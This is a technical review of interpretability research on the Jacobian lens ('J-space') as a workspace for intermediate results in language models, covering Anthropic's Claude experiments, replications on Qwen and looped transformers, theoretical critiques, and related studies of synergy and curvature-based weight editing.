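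The swap could still work for the wrong reason if the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of "6". In that case, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6" directly. In Sonnet 4.5's successful trials, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

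Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler alternative in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might represent general "Frenchness" and "capital city" in parallel and add them to get Paris, without ever identifying France as a separate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely, because swapping the country and swapping the capital should then work about equally well. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept (the country, in this example) worked much better.

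Longer calculations give stronger evidence that the model uses the intermediate results that the J-lens shows. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5, in the order of the calculation. The number 21 ranked first around layer 71, and 42 followed about eight layers later. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues then replaced different steps with the number 63. When 63 replaced 42, the model became much more likely to answer 70 (63 + 7). When 63 replaced 21, the model became more likely to answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7) instead. If the swap only pushed a number towards the output, both replacements would have had the same effect.

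The same method also worked on a word the model had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" when the model was at the start of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

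### The small part of a concept that changes the answer

A successful swap shows that J-lens directions can redirect an answer, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. For China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, which is a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the vector's variance.

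They ran the swap with each part on 90 questions:

| What they exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separately built vectors | 61% |
| The rest of those vectors | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space weights held at their original values | 6% |

The J-space part was therefore about twice as effective as the rest, despite its small size. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the fall from 28% to 6% to the rest acting mainly through the J-space. If someone inserts "France" outside the J-space, later layers write "France" into the J-space and then use it from there. Holding the weights fixed blocks that writing.

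But holding the weights fixed also keeps "China" in the J-space at full strength, so the later layers receive two conflicting signals. The 6% shows which signal has more influence when they conflict, not whether the rest of the vector would have had an effect if the J-space had contained neither country. Deleting the concept's J-space weights instead of freezing them would test this.

The difference was larger when the model only had to name something it had been told to think of. Swapping the J-space part put the replacement among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for an equally large change outside the J-space. The model's reports therefore seem to depend more exclusively on the J-space than its reasoning does.

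The information outside the J-space is also useful. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. A probe for Python code with its J-space part removed barely responded, although it responded strongly to real Python. The same happened with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. The model seems to keep what it has detected in the text separate from what an instruction tells it to consider, and the instruction mainly affects the J-space.

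### One representation for many questions

If the J-space holds intermediate results for general use, one edit should change the answers to different questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each question, an edit could have changed at most one answer. That holds only if the copies are independent. The swap covered a band of layers, so it could also have changed separate copies that later layers make from a common original.

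The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The matching answer came first in 76 of the 192 trials. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101.

These averages combine categories with very different success rates. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the 48 number swaps did. Months and animals fell in between. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, as measured by the cosine between its J-lens vector and the activation, because the swap then had little to remove.

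Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model works with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't match the tokens for number words. The calculation with 4 and 17 gives some support to the first possibility. Swapping the computed values 21 and 42 changed the answer, but swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, and the J-lens showed 21 only after the addition was complete. In the broadcast test, doubling the strength made some of the failed swaps work, which suggests that in those cases the vectors pointed roughly the right way but captured too little of the concept.

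Gurnee and colleagues also searched the model's weights for signs that many components use these directions. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it did not amplify the output directions of single neurons more than random ones. A small group of attention heads copied J-lens vectors between positions with unusual strength and accuracy. When the researchers injected a concept into the model's activations, the model could report it 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time with these heads disabled. Disabling random heads from the same layers had no such effect.

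Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems, point out a problem with this kind of evidence. The J-lens selects directions that strongly affect the model's output, so we would expect them to have large effects inside the model too, even if each acted through its own separate mechanism. The swaps are better evidence of shared use because each question required a different, specific answer.

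### What the model does without it

In one test of selectivity, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to direct questions on nearly every trial but largely didn't affect the model's ability to continue the passage or detect the interruption.

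"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks, whether or not the swap changed the answer. However, the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the passage was still full of Spanish words, and the model could copy its language from them.

The other main experiment avoids that weakness. To break lines in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many characters a line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and set three tasks. They then swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position:

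| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Effect of the swap in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Almost none | The line still broke in the same place |
| State the line's length | Some | "46" became "65" |
| Give the first letter of the length | The most | "F" (for forty) became "S" (for sixty) |

The pattern held across 11 passages. The model has the count in all three tasks, but the count enters the J-space only when a question requires it. The failed swap in the first task adds little by itself, since the J-space held almost nothing to exchange. The model broke its lines correctly while the count was missing from the J-lens, which is more informative.

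### Deleting the J-space across fourteen tasks

These swaps change one concept at a time. To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position and deleted the activation's projection onto each. They left alone the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion would not simply stop the model from saying its answer. They tested three strengths of deletion, which differed in how many layers they covered.

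| Outcome in Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost unaffected, even at the heaviest setting | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia questions, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
| Depends on whether the model writes out its steps | School mathematics (GSM8K) |

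At the heaviest deletion setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The same deletion changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less. Those predictions worsened most where the model had to infer something from context to predict the next word, such as the nationality of a botanist mentioned in a species name.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but translation and trivia are not obviously reasoning, and exam questions sometimes are. The results fit about as well with a division based on whether the model has to produce something that the prompt doesn't contain. It has to in all seven of the badly damaged tasks, while in all five of the unaffected ones it chooses from given options, classifies a text or copies a phrase from it. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among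 the things that don't involve the J-space, which fits the exam results but not the sharp fall in the trivia score. A fairer comparison would use the same questions with and without answer options.

On the mathematics problems, the deletion did substantially less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues say this is because the model can read a result such as "42" back from the written text instead of holding it in the J-space.

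That is plausible, but their procedure may also have contributed to the difference, because it doesn't delete words the model is about to say. Just before the model writes "42", that number is among its most likely next tokens, so the procedure keeps it. During silent arithmetic, 42 usually isn't a likely next token, so the procedure deletes it. Written reasoning was therefore partly protected from the deletion, as well as less dependent on the J-space.

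### Where it forms and how much it holds

The J-space behaves like a workspace only from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Within this range, the same words tend to stay at the top of the readout over several neighbouring tokens, as one would expect of a topic or an intermediate result. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next output token.

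These measurements all use the J-lens, which has to relate early layers to a distant final layer, so the early boundary might come from a weakness in the method. An experiment that partly avoids the J-lens suggests that the model itself changes at that depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as the proportions changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. A better lens might still be able to read something in earlier layers.

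A concept's role also depends on the layer. In one test, a sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Deleting "France" from layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Deleting it from layers 38–54 had almost no effect when the model had to name the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different one. The model apparently needs an early representation of a word to avoid saying it.

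The figure of 25 active vectors overstates how many separate ideas the J-space can hold, because several vectors often describe one idea. When Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-lens at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared after the first few words, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model was representing the category through its members. A new category replaced the old one within a few words.

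Some kinds of content interfere with each other more than others. When the researchers told the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two unrelated concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals, the concepts shared a token about as often as expected by chance. When the model had to concentrate on a concept and a silent calculation, the concept and the answer shared a token much less often than expected by chance (9% compared with 29%), and the share of trials in which the answer appeared at all fell from 95% to 72%. Calculation therefore seems to need more of the space than holding a word does.

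Dehaene and Naccache compare these numbers with the capacity of human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. They are two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, on which Gurnee and colleagues modelled their experiments. The theory holds that information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when the brain makes it accessible to many specialised processes at once. Butlin and colleagues are more cautious about the J-space's capacity, because the J-lens can't count concepts that have no token of their own.

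### Concepts that the J-lens misses

The restriction to single tokens is the method's main practical limit. "Blackmail" shows up only as the fragment "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to put together. A concept with no suitable token may not appear in any recognisable form. The restriction could also explain many of the failed swaps, since a J-lens vector that doesn't match the model's own direction for a concept can't move that concept properly.

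Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a second method, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that lead up to the word and averaged the activations just before it would appear. Replacing the resulting vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The same swap using J-lens vectors for the first fragment of each name did not produce this change. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

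A list of active words also leaves out how they fit together. The J-lens gives "spider", "legs" and "eight" both for the thought that spiders have eight legs and for the question of whether they do. The problem grows with longer reasoning. "Anna owes Paul money" and "Paul owes Anna money" contain the same words but have opposite consequences. The model must represent the difference somewhere, either outside the J-space or inside it in a form that the J-lens can't show. Gurnee and colleagues expect there to be structure that relates the words, but they haven't found it.

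Anthropic's researchers also can't say in advance which tasks will use the J-space. Their rule of thumb is that the model uses it when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for, and bypasses it when a task is routine. They chose tasks for which this distinction is clear, but it is unclear for many tasks of practical interest. The rule becomes circular if J-space use is the test of whether a task is routine. They also haven't identified the mechanism that puts a concept into the J-space, and they can't interpret some readouts.

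### A core for reasoning or a shared store?

The evidence favours viewing the J-space as a shared store that holds the results of one step for later steps to use, rather than as a reasoning core that carries out the inference. In the arithmetic example, the J-lens shows 21 and then 42, but the multiplication happens in the attention heads and feed-forward blocks between them. The first addition leaves hardly any trace in the J-space except its result. When Gurnee and colleagues traced how J-lens vectors at one layer influence those at the next, most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the activation outside the J-space.

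Like the result direction in the XOR network, the J-space carries answers that other components have computed. It is more informative because it holds several successive results, but each is still a value and not the operation that produced it. Nanda describes the J-space as a working memory and similarly distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithms. The J-lens finds variables, so if it shows 21 and then 43, we can see that a step went wrong, but we would have to study the weights to find out why.

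A shared store also fits the ablation results better. Ablating the J-space impaired translation, summarising and trivia as well as multi-step reasoning, as the shared-resource picture from neuroscience predicts. Because these other tasks also depend on it, the J-space is not separable in the strict sense.

The J-space may not be a single store. Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are available for both report and reasoning, but want more evidence that these form a unified whole. One group of representations could be available for arithmetic and another for creative writing, each through its own mechanisms, and the J-lens would still pick out both because both affect what the model says. The interference between a held concept and a calculation suggests that they share something. The attention heads that copy J-lens vectors suggest this too, but Butlin and colleagues consider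 that evidence inconclusive because the heads might serve only parts of the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues also report no retention test, which would keep only the 25 active vectors at each position and replace the rest of the activation with an average. In every swap, about 90% or more of the activation's variance stayed in place, including whatever the model needed to understand the question. The swaps therefore show that a small change in the J-space can redirect an answer, but not that the J-space alone can produce one. If the J-space is a store, reasoning should fail in a retention test, because the operations also need information from outside it.

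We also don't know how the J-space relates to the logic subspace, because none of the 14 tasks asked whether an argument is valid. The logic subspace's position in Qwen3-8B suggests that it carries a verdict. If it does, the verdict could be stored in the J-space like other results, and applying the J-lens to it might show words such as "valid" or "false". The verdict could also be a routine judgement that never enters the J-space, like the character count of a line that the model only has to continue.

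## Independent checks of the J-space result

The main J-space experiments used Claude models, whose weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat them exactly. But Anthropic released its code for the J-lens, and several groups have since fitted the lens to open models or worked out mathematically what it picks up.

### A replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia worked from an advance draft that Anthropic had shared. As Nanda reports in the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, they fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers, and repeated many of the experiments:

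| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Multilingual text | Held, for both reading and swapping concepts |
| Text with typos | Held |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate effect |
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak effect |
| Division of the layers into blocks | Visible but blurred |
| Two-step factual recall | Weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
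| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The blocks come from comparing how the J-lens vectors are arranged at different layers. In Qwen, the workspace layers looked like two or three overlapping bands.

Nanda's group fit the lens on 25 passages, while Anthropic used 1,000 prompts. The difference probably matters little, because Anthropic got almost as good a lens from ten prompts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) likewise found that 100 prompts gave nearly the same layer pattern as 1,000 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

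The two outright failures, on rhymes and arithmetic, matter most because those tasks provided some of the best evidence that Claude uses one unspoken result to compute the next. Nanda suggests that the failures may come from experimenter error or from Qwen being a weaker model, and still considers the core claims replicated. He accepts that models keep intermediate results in a space that the J-lens can partly read, but does not accept every detail of Anthropic's account of its structure.

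The group also reported a new finding about four Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Each stands for a whole phrase, meaning roughly "what does this mean" or "this sentence", and they appeared in the J-lens after ambiguous text. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun. When the researchers subtracted the four tokens' directions, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. If this holds up, the J-lens can sometimes show which operation a model is about to carry out as well as the values it works on. The evidence is preliminary. The group used two prompts for each kind of ambiguity and made the subtraction as strong as possible without making the text incoherent. Deleting the directions instead of subtracting them had little effect.

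Smaller checks on other models also found that the lens reads unspoken concepts. *J-Space* (2026) tried the spider question on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" led the J-lens readout at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This test used a single prompt and no intervention. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B and found a readable but suppressed token for 25 prompts with the J-lens and 21 with the logit lens, a modest gain.

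### Does the model ever think of France?

Nanda's doubt about two-step recall was that a model might reach Paris from "champagne" and "capital" without identifying France on the way. A small example shows why a successful swap can't rule this out. Let f stand for Frenchness, g for Chineseness, c for "country" and k for "capital city", all directions of length one at right angles to each other. Then:

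- France = f + c and China = g + c
- Paris = f + k and Beijing = g + k

The model gets Paris by adding f and k directly. Now apply Anthropic's swap of France for China to the activation f + k. The best-fitting weights are 2/3 for France and −1/3 for China. Exchanging them subtracts one France and adds one China:

f + k − (f + c) + (g + c) = g + k

On this account, swapping out the intermediate concept, France, changes the answer to Beijing even though the model never represented France as a step. Swapping Paris for Beijing makes exactly the same change, so the two swaps should work equally well at every layer.

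They didn't in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the intermediate took effect earlier and worked much better in the middle layers. For arithmetic, Anthropic found the same order of layers with concept vectors built by averaging activations, so the J-lens alone doesn't explain the timing there.

In Qwen, by contrast, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, and swapping the answer was more effective overall. Nanda thinks the facts that Qwen could combine without writing out the steps were too easy, with too many linearly related pairs like France and Paris. The objection may therefore hold for Qwen on these questions but not for Claude. A fairer test would use questions whose answers have no thematic link to the intermediate concept, such as the number of legs on a spider.

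### The same tests on looped transformers

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran a larger set of tests on three open models. Two are looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times. They included the third, Qwen3.6-27B, for comparison, which gives a second check on the model that Nanda's group used.

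| Test | Claude | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped-in concept among the top five reports | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| One swap changes answers to different questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Swapping the intermediate step of a two-step question | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Two-step questions answered correctly without a swap | – | 63% | 48% | 28% |
| Model names an injected concept | Over half | 0% | 31% | 0% |

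Qwen comes close to Claude on the three swap tests, a better result than Nanda's group got. Wang and Reid don't report swaps of the answer for comparison, so their two-step result leaves the France–Paris objection open. Swaps between number words never worked in either looped model, just as they never worked at normal strength in Claude.

Other findings did not carry over to Qwen. It never named an injected concept. When it had to hold a concept in mind and do a silent calculation, the lens detected the result in only one of 21 trials, which fits the failed arithmetic replication. When Qwen had to remember lists of words, 0.7 words were readable by one measure and 2.0 by another. Wang and Reid contrast this with a capacity of about 25 in Claude, but that figure is the number of active J-lens vectors, not readable words. About six words were readable in Anthropic's word-list test, so the gap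 is much smaller than their comparison suggests.

Deleting J-lens directions also did less damage in Qwen than in Claude. When Wang and Reid removed the ten directions that best reconstructed each activation, Qwen still correctly answered 64% of the questions it had previously gotten right, compared with 97% when they removed the directions of ten random tokens. Random directions are a lenient control. Claude's accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero under Anthropic's heaviest deletion, though the questions and procedures differed.

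Both looped models still had a workspace, but it was harder to access. A lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops, so Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop. For a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, these lenses showed "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. But the average linear map from the second loop to the third lost "Italy" almost completely. Ouro's training requires every loop to end in a state that the output layer can read. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its results into that form, and the next loop works out the concepts again.

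As a result, Ouro undoes many edits. Swapping a concept in only the second loop changed 21% of answers, while swapping it in the second, third and fourth loops changed 38%. In the failed trials, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 by the end of the second loop, then fell to 44 by the fourth, and the original answer returned to first place.

This repair can make deletion experiments misleading. When Wang and Reid deleted one concept's direction in Ouro's second loop, all 42 answers stayed correct, but only six did when they deleted ten directions there. An experimenter who deleted only one direction would have concluded that the model doesn't need its J-space at that depth.

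In Huginn, "Tokyo" stayed readable from the second or third repetition to the last because the model recomputed it each time from the original input, which it receives again at every repetition. When Wang and Reid cut off that input halfway through, the answer became unreadable within one repetition. When they substituted the input from a different prompt, the final answer switched to match that prompt in all 30 configurations, even when they replaced the input for only the last four repetitions. A word that stays in Claude's J-lens over many layers could also be recomputed rather than stored, because later layers can still get information from the prompt through attention.

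Wang and Reid tested one pretrained model of each type, and the models differ in size and training as well as in looping. Their results show that repeated layers are compatible with a workspace, but don't show which differences are due to looping.

### Why a model would need a working memory

Nanda already suspected that models have a working memory, for reasons that don't depend on the J-lens. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out the steps will probably find 7 first, and has to keep it in the residual stream for later layers to use.

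When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago at the word "Jordan", before it reaches "sport". Many later computations might reuse any of these facts, so it is efficient for "basketball" to have the same direction at a given layer whichever athlete it came from, much as programmers give shared code a fixed interface. Models often go on to output such words, so a direction's average effect on the output should roughly indicate which concept it represents.

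This argument makes a working memory plausible in any model that reasons silently over several steps, but it is weaker support for a memory that is compact and separate. It does not limit the number of directions, and in the Jordan example the memory is full of recalled facts, which should be separate from reasoning if the separability claim is right. Nanda also notes that a concept passed between just two circuits may not use the shared direction.

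The J-lens can only approximate such a memory because tokens don't match concepts one to one. Many concepts have no token of their own, and Butlin and colleagues point out that several tokens may also correspond to a single concept in the model, as with "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien".

Errors in a vector's direction also affect interventions more than readings. If a J-lens vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the model's true direction for a concept, a reading still captures 80% of the concept's strength, but deleting the vector leaves √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of it. If the deletion doesn't change the model's behavior, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

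### What the lens favours

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions the averaging favours. For a direction v of length one, the length of Jv is a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of v's effect on the final layer, ρ_τ measures how well those effects agree across later positions, and ρ_c measures how well they agree across contexts. Both ρ_τ and ρ_c lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one direction has the effect (1, 0) in each of two contexts, while a second has the effect (3, 0) in one and (−3, 0) in the other. The average effect is (1, 0) for the first direction and (0, 0) for the second, so the lens misses the second direction even though its effect in each context is three times as large.

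Reasoning may well depend on such directions. Ostrow and colleagues mention the instruction "today is opposite day", which changes what every later statement implies. A J-lens should be good at finding stable topics and results but poor at finding whatever changes their meaning from one context to the next.

Their theory also formalizes Butlin and colleagues' worry that the lens selects influential directions by design. In four open models, J-lens directions did have larger and more consistent effects than random ones. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether these directions form a workspace. They also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of the activation's variance, however small. A method that ignores variance will often pick directions with little of it, so the J-space's small share of variance is weaker evidence for a compact workspace than it may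 seem.

Wang and Reid go further and argue that the lens can't detect any concept that isn't currently influencing the next token. This doesn't follow from the lens's definition. J is one fixed matrix per layer, so the lens would miss an idle concept only if the model didn't store it along the usual direction. Claude's J-lens showed citrus fruits while the model copied an unrelated sentence.

### Shared neurons and no clear modules

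Dehaene and Naccache note that the J-space differs structurally from the workspace their theory predicts in the brain, which consists of neurons with long connections, concentrated in particular regions. The J-space has no units of its own, because its directions use the same neurons as everything else in the network. Removing neurons therefore cannot isolate it, and it can only be separated by direction, though directions may overlap. They doubt that this difference affects how the workspace functions, and recordings from the prefrontal cortex hint that brains may also use overlapping codes.

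They also describe a preliminary test that Anthropic ran at their suggestion. The model saw sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" ended with "river". Deleting the J-space impaired the model's completion when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. This supports the view that the J-space holds information across intervening words.

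Butlin and colleagues consider the processing outside the J-space. In classical workspace theory, the workspace connects specialised modules that each do sophisticated work alone. Anthropic's researchers say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space is organised this way. It may consist of many circuits that are entangled to varying degrees. Such a system could still have a workspace, but "outside the J-space" would then mean everything the lens doesn't pick up, rather than a set of identifiable abilities that survive without the J-space.

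That remainder can include decisions. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models use answers from outside sources, such as a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). In tests with logical constraints, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time. In a Llama model, the state that controlled whether the model adopted the answer was entirely outside the J-space and separate from the verdict the model could state. Qwen showed the same separation.

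This is the clearest counterexample so far to the idea that flexible decisions pass through the J-space. However, it may only reflect a limit of the J-lens. No single token means "go with the calculator", so a J-lens would miss such a decision even if the model stored it with its other intermediate results.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) also points to the middle layers, using a method that doesn't involve the J-lens. It measures synergy, the information that two sources provide only in combination. For example, if a and b are independent random bits, neither alone gives any information about a XOR b, but together they determine it, so the full one bit of information is synergistic. If two sources are copies of each other, the information they provide is redundant.

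Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the size of every attention head's output over 100 generated tokens. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the pair's next state was synergistic and how much was redundant. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. This pattern held in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they measured expert modules instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

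They then added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, which reduced accuracy on the MATH benchmark more than adding noise to random heads or the most redundant ones. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half of the heads improved a small mathematics model more than training the redundant half. With ordinary supervised training, it made no difference which half they trained.

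Like Anthropic's result, this one points to the middle layers. But the effect may come from the heads' depth rather than their synergy, because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the comparison heads came from the whole model or mostly from its ends. Disturbing less synergistic heads from the same layers would show whether synergy itself matters.

The method also can't show whether this core and the J-space are the same. It reduces each head's output to its length and discards the direction, which is all that the J-lens uses. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the method covers only pairs of heads, so it can miss information that takes three or more heads to provide. Rosas also worked on the original study. A quarter of all attention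 heads is also far from a compact subspace. The study supports the idea that middle layers combine information, but a model could do this with or without a separable core for reasoning.

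## Evidence from weights and training

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed, unlike its activations. Researchers can delete some of the weights, or compare them before and after a model gets better at reasoning. Some changes that improve reasoning are very small, but a small change in the weights doesn't imply a small subspace of activations.

For example, suppose a block of the network adds g·f(x) to the residual stream, where f(x) is a vector and g is a single weight. Raising g from 0 to 1 changes one number, but it adds f(x), which may vary along thousands of dimensions. Conversely, suppose training adds 0.01 times the identity matrix to a weight matrix. This change has full rank, but if the matrix's inputs always lie along one direction u, its outputs change only along u.

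### Deleting weights that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2025) tried to remove memorised text from a model's weights and checked which other abilities got worse. They ranked parts of the weights by loss curvature. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and its curvature in a given direction measures how sharply it bends upwards as the weights move that way.

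The exact curvature of a large model is too expensive to compute, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, it needs two averages over a sample of text, here about 20 million tokens. One is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector going into W. The other is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient at the output of W, meaning how strongly the loss responds to small changes there. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the first average, and uᵢ and λᵢ those of the second. The weight matrix is then a sum of components, each with its own estimated curvature:

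W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with curvature λᵢμⱼ for the component uᵢvⱼᵀ

A component has high curvature if inputs often extend along vⱼ and predictions are sensitive to changes along uᵢ. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones until they made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. If the λ values are 9 and 1 and the μ values are 4 and 1, the four curvatures are the products 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first makes up 72% of the total of 50, so the edit would keep only that component.

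Deleting the low-curvature components targets memorised text, even though earlier research linked such text to high curvature, because each memorised passage has its own sharp direction and the curvature is averaged over all passages. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 along a private direction and 5 along a direction that all of them share. The average curvature is then only 0.1 along each private direction, but still 5 along the shared one.

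They edited two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. These are some of the results:

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
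| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Working out who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

In the main comparison, Merullo and colleagues report that scores after the edit were 95–106% of the original on logic tasks, 93–99% on questions with a source text, 74–86% on factual questions answered from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. The edit also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

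### Why arithmetic and logic part company

On one GSM8K problem, the edit impaired the model's arithmetic but not its plan for solving the problem. The edited model's solution matched the original model's word for word until the final sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses on few other texts. In either case, the relevant weights would have low average curvature. Activations on arithmetic problems extend unusually far along the low-curvature directions, which fits both explanations, and the researchers say they can't decide between them.

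The split may depend on whether a task requires a running total, rather than on whether it is mathematics or logic. Two other tasks that require one also got worse. Accuracy on counting objects fell about as much as on GSM8K, and accuracy on checking whether a list of movements leads back to the start fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. The logic tasks that held up mostly involve choosing among a few values named in the prompt, so a slightly imprecise representation could still give the right answer, whereas one wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

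A general sensitivity to damage doesn't explain the whole loss in arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues also tested a rival method that switches off selected weights to suppress memorised text, with a similar effect on perplexity. It lowered GSM8K only to 61.0% and multi-step arithmetic only to 27.2%, but it harmed several language tasks more than the curvature edit did. General sensitivity may explain the loss in counting, which fell to 45.6% under the rival method too.

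Kean and Boix-Adsera found the opposite pattern: deleting their logic subspace ruined performance on syllogisms but left multiplication largely intact. The two results resemble a double dissociation between logic and arithmetic, and they are evidence against treating both as one ability, as Han and colleagues did. But they come from different models and different kinds of deletion. The comparison is also weakest on the task closest to the syllogisms, judging whether arguments are valid, because OLMo-2 was already near chance. It scored 54% before the edit and 52% after it, and guessing gives 50%.

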